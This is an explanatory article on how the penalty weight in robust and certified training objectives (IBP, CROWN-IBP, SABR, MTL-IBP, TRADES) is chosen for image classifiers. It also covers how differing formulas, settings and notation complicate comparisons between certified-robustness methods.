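# Choosing the penalty weight in robust training objectives, and its effect on comparisons between certified-robustness methods

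## What the penalty weight does in a robust training objective

A neural network that classifies images can be right about nearly every ordinary image and still go wrong when someone changes an image very slightly. Robust training tries to prevent this. Ordinary training adjusts the network to minimise a loss, a number that is large when the network gives wrong or unsure answers on the training images. Robust training also minimises a second quantity, which is large when small changes to the input could alter the answer. A network that resists small changes usually gets fewer ordinary images right, so the researcher has to choose a penalty weight, the number that sets how much the second quantity counts relative to the loss.

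### Adversarial perturbations and the min-max problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly visible change can make a network misclassify an image. They found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's error. A common example, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly until it is altered, though a person sees no difference. Making such images takes little computation. The attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

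Under the most common definition, a change is "small" if no pixel value changes by more than ε, the perturbation radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, each pixel can change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The allowed inputs fill a box around the original.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a training problem with two nested parts:

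minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over all δ in the box of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, f the network, θ its parameters, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging allowed change to each image, and the outer minimisation searches for parameters that keep the loss low under that change. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no allowed change can flip the network's answer, including changes found by future attacks.

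### Bounding the worst case from both sides

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for networks of useful size. Most of these networks alternate layers of multiplication and addition with ReLUs, functions that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. If we know which ReLUs pass their input and which output zero, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to handle, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Its solver handled networks of 300 ReLUs, while the largest of the three networks that *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) trained on small images has 230,000.

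Training therefore uses estimates of the maximum loss, and an attack is one way to get them. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box, takes steps that raise the loss, and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it. The loss at the final point, called the adversarial loss, cannot exceed the true maximum because that point is an allowed input, but it can fall short. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested to them that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient-based attacks but little evidence about other attacks. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that a network still classifies correctly after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts at ε = 0.1, although exhaustive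 search finds an allowed change that makes the same network classify it as a two.

A verifier gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The verifier in common use that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes the whole box of inputs through the network one layer at a time. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, illustrates IBP with the network y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1. This network is small enough to work through by hand, and y can be read as the margin, the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one.

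1. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The ReLU turns everything negative into zero, so its output lies between 0 and 2.
3. Subtracting from 2 swaps the ends: y lies between 2 − 2 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2.

Three lines of arithmetic are enough to prove that the margin stays at or above zero for infinitely many inputs. On a real network, this takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

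The interval happens to be exact in this example, but it no longer is if we add one more neuron. Let z = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with the same inputs. IBP gives each ReLU the range 0 to 2, so it bounds z between −2 and 2. But the first ReLU reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and the second only when x2 = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once, and the true minimum of z is 0. IBP's lower bound is too low because IBP keeps a separate range for each neuron and loses the dependence between them.

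The effect on the loss is large. For two classes the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The true worst case, a margin of 0, gives 0.69. IBP's margin of −2 gives 2.13. Suppose also that a PGD attack starts at x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0, where both ReLUs output zero and the loss is flat. It never moves, and it returns a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13. These three numbers are an instance of a general ordering, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, state for any network:

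adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

where the verified loss is the one computed from the verifier's bounds.

IBP is an incomplete verifier because a negative lower bound on the margin doesn't show whether the network is vulnerable or the bound is just loose. A complete verifier can determine which by splitting the problem and bounding each part again, a procedure called branch and bound. Cutting the box above in two at x2 = 0 raises IBP's lower bound on z from −2 to −1 in each half, and further cuts bring it closer to the true minimum of 0. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that for image networks, the split usually separates the two states of a ReLU instead of cutting the input box. Branch and bound decides every case if given enough time, but this can take too long, so researchers set a time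 limit per image. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes before falling back on a weaker check, and counted any image still undecided as a failure.

### Natural and certified accuracy

Natural accuracy and certified accuracy summarise the result. Natural accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within ε changes the answer, so it cannot exceed natural accuracy. Images that the verifier cannot decide count as failures, so certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit, and a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network. Many papers also report adversarial accuracy, the percentage of images on which the network withstands a particular attack, but this does not guarantee that it would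 withstand others.

### Two ways to write the mixture

Most training objectives in this field fit one of two patterns:

natural loss + λ × robustness term

(1 − w) × natural loss + w × robust loss

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses the additive pattern but writes the weight as 1/λ, so a larger λ means a smaller penalty weight. Mao and colleagues use the weighted average.

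If the same robustness quantity stands in both, the patterns are interchangeable. Write N for the natural loss and R for the robust one. For any w below 1,

(1 − w)N + wR = (1 − w) × [ N + (w / (1 − w)) R ]

The factor 1 − w is a positive constant, so it rescales the objective without changing its minimisers. The two patterns therefore have the same minimisers when λ = w/(1 − w), or equivalently w = λ/(1 + λ). A weight of w = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, w = 0.9 to λ = 9, and w = 0.99 to λ = 99. Evenly spaced trial values of w therefore give unevenly spaced values of λ.

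Zhang and colleagues penalise the difference between the network's output on an image and its output on a perturbed copy, without reference to the label, whereas the robust loss in *CTBENCH* measures the error on the true label, so no formula converts a weight on one into a weight on the other. Where the conversion does apply, any further term in the objective, such as a penalty on large parameters, needs the same rescaling to keep its relative importance. Training runs can also differ even when the minimisers are the same, because the factor 1 − w shrinks every gradient, and plain gradient descent with an unchanged learning rate then takes a different path.

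### The two extremes

When the penalty weight is zero, the robustness term vanishes and the objective reduces to ordinary training. When the weight is very large, the outcome depends on what the term contains. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its error under perturbation is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and no perturbation changes its answer, so both of its error rates are 50%. Zhang and colleagues' objective leads to the first classifier as the weight goes to zero and to the second as the weight grows without limit.

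Setting w = 1 is less drastic when the robust loss includes the label. The natural loss drops out of the formula, but the network still has to learn the classes, because the box contains the original image and so the worst-case loss is never smaller than the natural loss.

Between the extremes, changing the weight affects both natural accuracy and accuracy under attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised theirs from 0.1 to 5 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and natural accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. High accuracy under attack does not guarantee high certified accuracy, because a network trained only on the adversarial loss may resist attacks well even though verifiers can prove almost nothing about it. Training only on the verified loss produces networks that are easy to verify but, according to De Palma (2026) in *Learning Better Certified Models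 from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, have significantly worse standard performance. Many recent methods therefore use the weight to balance the adversarial loss against the verified loss.

### What the weight is not

The radius ε also appears in the objective, but it defines the task. Certified accuracy at 2/255 measures robustness to smaller perturbations than certified accuracy at 8/255, so a researcher who lowers ε has made the problem easier without solving the original one any better. The penalty weight is part of the solution, and two people working on the same task may choose different values.

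The training radius need not equal the test radius. Mao and colleagues train at 0.2 for a test at 0.1 on one benchmark. The training radius is then a setting, and the test radius alone defines the task. Learning rate, number of training passes and batch size are also settings, but they affect how the optimiser searches and how far it gets, while the penalty weight changes the function it minimises. All of these can shift the final accuracies, which is one reason the effect of the weight is hard to isolate.

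### The usual benchmarks

Published comparisons concentrate on three data sets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of colour photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, with a radius of 1/255, a single brightness step. The usual network is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than ten million parameters. Mao and colleagues trained it on all five tasks, with these results in per cent:

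| Data set and ε | Standard training: natural | PGD training: natural | PGD training: adversarial | IBP training: natural | IBP training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 98.87 | 98.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.54 | 93.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 35.93 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
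| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 26.77 | 19.82 |

The IBP columns are at or near the robust extreme, since the search for w covered only values from 0.7 to 1. The PGD networks have a certified accuracy of roughly zero on every task. This estimate comes from only ten images per network, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. A network certifiable on a fifth of its images would still fail all ten about one time in ten, but the result was the same on all five tasks, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

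In the CIFAR-10 row at 8/255, the PGD network withstands attack on 35.93% of images, and the IBP network is provably robust on 35.28%. The IBP network's provable robustness comes with a 30-point drop in natural accuracy.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the network is for, which a benchmark does not specify. Other networks have accuracies between those in the columns, and the penalty weight largely determines which pair of accuracies a paper reports. The data set, the radius and the min-max problem do not determine the right weight. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, conclude that the field has no clear view of what a well-performing configuration is. When two methods are compared using one pair of accuracies each, the difference may come from the methods or from the weights chosen for them.

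## How the weight enters each method, and why equal values are not equal

Each of the main certified training methods has a number between 0 and 1 that moves training towards or away from provable robustness, but a good value for one method can't simply be reused in another. A value of 0.01 can be a sensible setting in one formula and almost no penalty in another, and in one method the number is the width of a box rather than a multiplier.

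### IBP and the share κ

Gowal and colleagues train on

κ × natural loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss

where the verified loss comes from IBP bounds. Because κ is the share of the natural loss, it runs backwards compared with a penalty weight: raising κ weakens the pressure towards robustness. In terms of the weight w on the robust loss, w = 1 − κ.

The value of κ also changes during training. Gowal and colleagues start at κ = 1 and slowly lower it to 1/2, while they raise the perturbation radius from 0 to its final value. At radius 0 the box is a single point, so the two losses coincide and κ has no effect. They start gradually because IBP bounds are very loose early in training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on these bounds alone often diverges.

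The final value of 1/2 is about the closest this literature comes to a recommended weight. Gowal and colleagues found that it works well on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a reduced-size ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. However, *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), which describes the same schedule, calls finding the right schedule for each new data set problematic and time-consuming. Equal weights also don't give the two losses equal influence. If the natural loss is 0.1 and the verified loss is 2, the verified term makes up 95% of the total at κ = 1/2.

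In 2021 Shi and colleagues dropped the transition and trained on the verified loss without the natural loss, and most later methods did the same. Mao and colleagues found that the way existing code handled batch normalisation was an obstacle to restoring the natural loss. Batch normalisation layers rescale their inputs using the average and spread of a batch of images. The code used different averages for the natural and robust losses, so the two losses were in effect computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues fixed this and could then search over w. Kaulen and colleagues also restored κ. They found that its starting and final values were highly important for IBP on every benchmark they analysed, and that the better settings often gave the natural loss more weight than earlier work had.

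### CROWN-IBP and its second coefficient

CROWN is a verifier that encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, which usually gives tighter bounds than IBP on an arbitrary network but takes much longer. CROWN-IBP saves time by using IBP for the inner layers and CROWN only for the final outputs. Zhang, Chen and their co-authors train on

κ × natural loss + (1 − κ) × L( (1 − β) × IBP margin + β × CROWN-IBP margin )

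where L turns a margin into a loss, and both margins are lower bounds on the true one. Any average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the second term never falls below the true worst-case loss, whatever β is. On paper, then, β does not trade robustness against accuracy. It only selects which bound the network learns to satisfy.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that bounds from straight-line relaxations constrain the network too strongly at large radii. When they trained a small MNIST network with an earlier method that uses such bounds, the size of the weights in one layer failed to grow and even began to shrink once the radius reached about 0.2. They therefore start with β = 1, for stability, and lower it to 0, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they keep it at 1. A later search by Kaulen and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10 the final β should be high at 2/255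 and near zero at 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues also compared schedules for κ. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ending at κ = 1/2 instead of holding κ at 0 raised CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy from 45.98% to 54.53% and lowered its certified accuracy from 33.06% to 30.45%, as expected. On MNIST at 0.3, the same change raised natural accuracy from 97.16% to 98.18% and certified accuracy from 92.35% to 92.98%. If κ only selected a point on a fixed trade-off curve, the two accuracies could not both rise. They probably did because the natural loss steadies the optimiser, which would mean that κ affects both the target of training and how close training gets to it.

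### SABR: a box size that acts as a weight

SABR, a method from 2023, has no multiplier in its loss. As De Palma and colleagues describe it, the loss for each image takes three steps:

1. An attack searches the full perturbation box for a damaging input.
2. A smaller box, with sides τ times as long, goes around that input. If it would stick out of the full box, it slides inwards until it fits.
3. IBP bounds the margin over the small box, and the loss comes from that bound.

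At τ = 0, the small box is a single point and the loss is the adversarial loss. At τ = 1, it fills the full box and the loss is the verified loss. Raising τ therefore has a similar effect to raising a penalty weight.

The earlier toy margin, z = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), shows how unevenly SABR's loss can respond to τ. The attack was stuck at x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0, and the adversarial, worst-case and verified losses were 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. For any τ up to 0.25, the small box doesn't reach the region where a ReLU switches on, so the loss stays at 0.13. At τ = 0.5, the box runs from −1 to 0 in x1 and from −0.5 to 0.5 in x2. Each ReLU can reach at most 0.5, so IBP gives a lower bound of 1 on the margin, and the loss is 0.31. The loss then rises quickly, to 0.97 at τ = 0.75. Because the loss at τ = 0.5 is below the true worst case, SABR's training loss is not guaranteed to be an upper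 bound on the worst-case loss.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR multiplies the intermediate bounds by 0.8 at each ReLU, in addition to the reduction from τ. CNN7 has six ReLU layers, and 0.8⁶ is about 0.26, so comparing only values of τ can miss a substantial effect on the final bounds.

### Three formulas that share the letter α

De Palma and colleagues propose three losses that mix an attack with IBP bounds:

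- MTL-IBP: (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × verified loss
- CC-IBP: L( (1 − α) × adversarial margin + α × verified margin )
- Exp-IBP: (adversarial loss)^(1 − α) × (verified loss)^α

MTL-IBP averages the two losses. CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes a single loss. Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to multiplying powers of the losses. In all three, α takes a value from 0 to 1 and, unlike κ, stays constant throughout training.

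In De Palma and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy falls steadily as α rises. Certified accuracy under a complete verifier is less predictable and can rise before it falls.

The effect of α also depends on which loss it balances the verified loss against. De Palma and colleagues tried replacing the attacked image with the original one, which turns MTL-IBP into the IBP mixture with w = α. They raised α to compensate, but certified accuracy at 2/255 still dropped from 63.24% to 36.09%. Mao and colleagues added a natural loss to the MTL-IBP mixture, so their objective has three losses. On TinyImageNet they use w = 0.7 and α = 0.05, so the natural loss gets 30% of the total weight, the adversarial loss 66.5%, and the verified loss 3.5% rather than 5%.

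### Expressive losses and the inequalities between them

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses *expressive* if it meets these conditions:

- for every α from 0 to 1, the loss lies between the adversarial loss and the verified loss;
- it changes continuously with α and increases as α rises;
- it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the verified loss at α = 1.

They prove that MTL-IBP, CC-IBP, Exp-IBP and SABR all satisfy the definition, with τ replacing α in SABR. The definition fixes a loss's values at the two ends of the weight's range and the direction in which it changes between them, but not how fast it changes.

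"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" proves that, at equal α, neither the CC-IBP loss nor the Exp-IBP loss ever exceeds the MTL-IBP loss. This holds for CC-IBP because the usual classification loss is convex in the margins, so the loss at a weighted average of two points is never more than the same weighted average of their losses. It holds for Exp-IBP because a weighted geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean with the same weights.

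On the toy network, the four methods give these training losses:

| Coefficient (α or τ) | SABR | Exp-IBP | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

At a coefficient of 0.25, the MTL-IBP loss is a quarter of the way from the adversarial loss to the verified loss, while the SABR loss still equals the adversarial loss. The proofs show that the MTL-IBP loss is at least as large as the CC-IBP and Exp-IBP losses on every network, but the rest of the order in this table is specific to this example.

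### What one α is worth in another formula

The gap matters more when the verified loss is far larger than the adversarial loss. Take invented values of 0.5 for the adversarial loss and 20 for the verified loss, with α = 0.01:

- MTL-IBP gives 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.695.
- Exp-IBP gives 0.5^0.99 × 20^0.01 ≈ 0.519.

The same α raises the loss by 39% in one formula and by 4% in the other. To reach a loss of 0.695, Exp-IBP needs α ≈ 0.09, about nine times as much. CC-IBP needs about 0.021 if there are only two classes.

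The factor of nine depends on the losses, so it can't serve as a fixed rule for converting one method's α to the other's. Exp-IBP needs only about twice MTL-IBP's α to match it if the verified loss is 2 instead of 20, and about 27 times as much if the loss is 200. Real losses differ from image to image and change throughout training, so an α that matches on one batch won't match on the next.

Two losses with the same value can still affect training differently, because training follows the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with the network's parameters. In MTL-IBP, the verified loss's gradient is weighted α/(1 − α) times as heavily as the adversarial loss's gradient. Differentiating the Exp-IBP formula gives the same ratio multiplied by (adversarial loss)/(verified loss), which is 1/40 here. To balance the two gradients as MTL-IBP does at α = 0.01, Exp-IBP needs α ≈ 0.29, rather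 than the 0.09 that matches the loss value. The equivalent weight therefore depends on whether the loss value or the gradient balance is matched.

The best reported values of α also differ between methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues find the best trade-offs for MTL-IBP with α between 0.001 and 0.01, for CC-IBP around 0.01, and for Exp-IBP in a narrow band around 0.1. A researcher who set α = 0.01 for all three methods to make the comparison fair would be running Exp-IBP at about a tenth of its best setting.

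At 8/255, however, the best trade-offs lie around α = 0.5 for all three, as expected if the two losses are close. For example, with an adversarial loss of 1.5 and a verified loss of 2, MTL-IBP gives 1.75 at α = 0.5 and Exp-IBP gives 1.73, so the choice of formula hardly matters. De Palma and colleagues' certification results fit this explanation. At 8/255, IBP alone certifies 34.64% of test images for their MTL-IBP network, nearly as many as the 35.44% that branch and bound certifies. At 2/255, IBP certifies none and branch and bound certifies 63.24%. The bounds used in the verified loss are therefore nearly tight enough to match branch and bound at 8/255, but far too loose at 2/255.

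### Other settings that act at the same time

Most of these objectives also include an L1 regularisation term, which is a small multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the network's parameters. In ordinary training this term discourages overfitting. Here it also directly affects the verified loss, because IBP multiplies the width of each interval by the absolute values of a layer's weights, so smaller weights produce narrower intervals.

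A small coefficient can produce a large penalty because it multiplies a sum over all the network's parameters. De Palma and colleagues use coefficients from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If a network has ten million parameters with an average size of 0.01, their sizes add up to 100,000, and a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁶ gives a penalty of 0.3, more than half of the adversarial loss in the example above.

Mao and colleagues varied this coefficient for IBP training. On TinyImageNet, raising it from 0 to 10⁻⁵ increased natural accuracy from 25.68% to 26.77% and certified accuracy from 19.04% to 19.82%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.45% with a coefficient of 0, 55.99% at 10⁻⁶, and 54.11% at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The small gain at 10⁻⁶ could be noise, since certified accuracy for this method has a standard deviation of 0.68 points between repeated runs. The drop of 1.34 points at 5 × 10⁻⁶ is less likely to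 be noise.

Another term, the warm-up regulariser from Shi and colleagues (2021), applies only early in training, while the radius is still growing. It penalises IBP bounds that grow too fast from layer to layer and balances the numbers of active and inactive ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both give it a weight of 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on TinyImageNet, values that De Palma and colleagues took from the original code. Kaulen and colleagues found that a weight below the inherited 0.2 gave CROWN-IBP strictly better trade-offs on TinyImageNet.

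The training radius can also act as a weight. A larger box makes the verified loss larger, which increases its influence at an unchanged α or κ. Zhang and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 networks at 1.1 times the test radius. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues keep the IBP box at 2/255 but let the attack search out to 4.2/255, which makes the adversarial loss more prominent. The mixture is then no longer guaranteed to increase with α, because an attacked image outside the IBP box can have a higher loss than the verified loss. The MTL-IBP loss still can't fall below the other two mixtures, because convexity and the inequality between means don't depend on whether the adversarial or the verified loss is larger.

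Kaulen and colleagues tuned all of these settings together, along with the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the strength of the attack. They then estimated how much of the variation in predicted accuracy each setting accounts for. The main coefficients, τ for SABR and α for MTL-IBP, were highly important on every benchmark. But the scaling of the training radius also affected SABR's trade-off on every benchmark, and the training and attack radii affected MTL-IBP's on many. They conclude that the trade-off depends on complex interactions between several settings, which is a problem for anyone who tunes α alone and holds the others fixed.

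### One letter, several meanings

Copying a value from a paper is risky even within one method, because papers use the same letters for different quantities:

| Letter | Meaning | Used this way by |
|---|---|---|
| κ | share of the natural loss | Gowal and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues (CROWN-IBP); Kaulen and colleagues |
| κ | share of the verified loss | De Palma and colleagues |
| λ | SABR's box ratio | De Palma and colleagues; Mao and colleagues |
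| λ | coefficient of L1 regularisation, and also of the warm-up regulariser | De Palma and colleagues |
| τ | SABR's box ratio | Kaulen and colleagues |
| τ | share of the verified loss in MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues |
| α | share of the verified loss in MTL-IBP | De Palma and colleagues; Kaulen and colleagues |
| α | slope of a line that bounds a ReLU from below | Zhang and colleagues (CROWN-IBP) |

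The two uses of κ are the most likely to mislead readers, because κ = 1 means training on the verified loss alone in De Palma and colleagues' notation but turns robust training off in Gowal and colleagues' formula.

Consistent notation would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't make a reference value possible. De Palma and colleagues' α = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 applies to the MTL-IBP formula with cross-entropy as the loss, IBP bounds over 2/255, an eight-step attack over 4.2/255, an L1 coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a warm-up regulariser with weight 0.5, and no natural loss after the first pass through the data. In a different formula, 0.004 may be equivalent to a weight a tenth as large. With a different attack radius or regularisation, it multiplies different losses. Even in principle, nobody could name a correct α without fixing the formula, the scale of the losses and all the settings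 that act alongside it.

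## Why theory does not supply a reference value

Once a researcher has fixed the formula and every setting that acts alongside it, a penalty weight has a definite meaning, but the researcher must still pick its value. Error bounds, duality and constrained optimisation usually only relate the weight to some other number, which the researcher then has to choose.

### The weight as an exchange rate

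In the training objective N + λR, N is the natural loss, R is the robust loss and λ is the penalty weight. If both losses are smooth and training reaches a minimum, a small change to the parameters leaves the sum unchanged to first order. Any small change that lowers R must therefore raise N by λ times as much. At λ = 2, for example, the last small reduction in robust loss raised natural loss by twice that amount. On a graph of N against R, the trade-off curve has slope −λ at this minimum.

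The weight fixes the slope, but where the curve has that slope depends on the curve. Take a model with a single parameter θ, a natural loss of aθ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and a robust loss of b(1 − θ)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

2aθ − 2λb(1 − θ) = 0, so θ* = λb / (a + λb)

With a = b = 1 and λ = 1, training settles at θ = 0.5, halfway between the two optima. If b is 25 instead, the same λ = 1 gives θ = 0.96, and the natural loss rises from 0.25 to 0.92. Setting λ = 0.04 returns θ to 0.5.

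Solving for the weight makes the difficulty plain. To reach a given compromise θ, the researcher needs

λ = (a/b) × θ/(1 − θ)

The factor θ/(1 − θ) expresses a preference, which theory could perhaps leave to the user. The factor a/b is a property of the problem that compares how steeply the two losses rise as the model moves away from their respective optima. In a real network, the equivalent quantities depend on the images, the architecture, the radius and, for a verified loss, the looseness of the bounds. Nobody knows them before training, and they change during training.

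The tradeoff is also measured in units of loss, while papers report percentages of images. A network can lower its loss by becoming more confident about images it already classifies correctly, which doesn't change its accuracy. So even a researcher who knew the slope of the loss curve wouldn't know how many points of natural accuracy are lost for each point of certified accuracy gained.

### Compromises that no weight selects

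A second limitation of weighted sums is that some networks on the trade-off curve may not minimize the sum for any weight. In a hypothetical example with three networks, A has N = 0 and R = 1, B has N = 0.6 and R = 0.6, and C has N = 1 and R = 0. Neither A nor C beats B on both losses, so B belongs on the trade-off curve. The weighted sum N + λR is λ for A, 0.6 + 0.6λ for B and 1 for C. B has a lower sum than A only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower sum than C only if λ is below 0.67. No weight meets both conditions, so B is never selected, and the choice jumps from A to C as λ rises past 1. If B's losses were both 0.4, every weight between 0.67 and 1.5 would select it.

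No penalty weight selects B because the curve is non-convex there, meaning that it bulges away from the origin. How much this matters is debatable. Using A on a random 40% of inputs and C on the rest would give average losses of 0.6 and 0.4, which is better than B. But most people want to deploy one network, and for them B may be the best option.

Some indirect evidence from certified training suggests that the limitation is mild. MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum of the adversarial and verified losses, while CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing a loss, so this argument doesn't apply to it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues report 80.11% natural and 63.24% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP, and 80.09% and 63.78% for CC-IBP. The gap would probably be bigger if weighted sums were missing a large and valuable part of the curve.

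### What the TRADES bound says about λ

TRADES, the adversarial training method of Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to having a theorem behind its weight. It starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Both errors count once, so there is no weight to choose between them. The weight appears when smooth losses replace both terms, which is necessary because an error count has no useful gradient for training.

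For two classes, let the score f(x) be positive for one class and negative for the other. The theorem says that the robust error, minus the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve, is at most

ψ⁻¹(excess natural loss) + average of [ maximum over x′ in the box of φ(f(x) f(x′)/λ) ]

Here φ is the smooth loss, and ψ⁻¹ converts excess smooth loss into excess error. The inequality holds for every λ > 0, so it gives no basis for choosing λ.

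The λ that makes the bound tightest depends on the scale of the network's outputs, which keeps changing during training. Suppose φ is the hinge loss, max(1 − z, 0), and the worst-case product f(x) f(x′) is 2 on 90% of images and −1 on the other 10%. The second term is then 0.2 at λ = 1, 0.15 at λ = 2 and 0.575 at λ = 4, and λ = 2 is the best choice. If all of the network's scores double, its answers stay the same, but the products become 8 and −4, and the best λ becomes 8.

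A companion theorem shows that the bound can't be improved in general, because for any level of robust error there exist a data distribution, a classifier and a λ that make it almost exact. It doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is such a distribution, or what λ would be if it were. Zhang and colleagues also measured the bound's tightness on real data, using a network that distinguishes handwritten ones from threes. The gap between the two sides of the bound was between 0.0059 and 0.0068 for the four values of λ they tried, from 2 to 5. It was smallest at λ = 5, which also had the lowest accuracy under attack, 99.34% compared with 99.43% at λ = 2. These differences are tiny, but they give no reason to think that the λ with the tightest bound produces the best network.

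The loss used in training is further still from the theorem, and its λ has little in common with the theorem's λ. Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and use λ to account for it, the trade-off itself and the quality of the approximation. For more than two classes, they also move λ from inside the loss to outside it, where 1/λ multiplies the whole penalty. This changes the penalty's value. When the product f(x) f(x′) is zero, φ(0/λ) equals φ(0) whatever λ is, but φ(0)/λ is six times φ(0) when 1/λ = 6.

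### How six became a convention

That leaves experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ten values of the penalty weight 1/λ on two data sets. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Weight (1/λ) | MNIST: natural | MNIST: under attack | CIFAR-10: natural | CIFAR-10: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41 | 91.09 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 99.38 | 92.18 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 99.28 | 94.75 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
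| 2 | 99.29 | 95.45 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 99.24 | 95.57 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 99.16 | 95.65 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 99.16 | 95.65 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

They conclude that the method is "not very sensitive" to λ and works well for weights from 1 to 10. This is fair for MNIST, where raising the weight from 1 to 5 lowers natural accuracy by 0.12 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.9. But on CIFAR-10, the same change lowers natural accuracy by 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 6.0.

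The tradeoff between natural accuracy and accuracy under attack also changes a lot as the penalty weight increases. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 1 to 2 adds 3.5 points of accuracy under attack and lowers natural accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points and lowers natural accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.7 points under attack with no measurable loss of natural accuracy.

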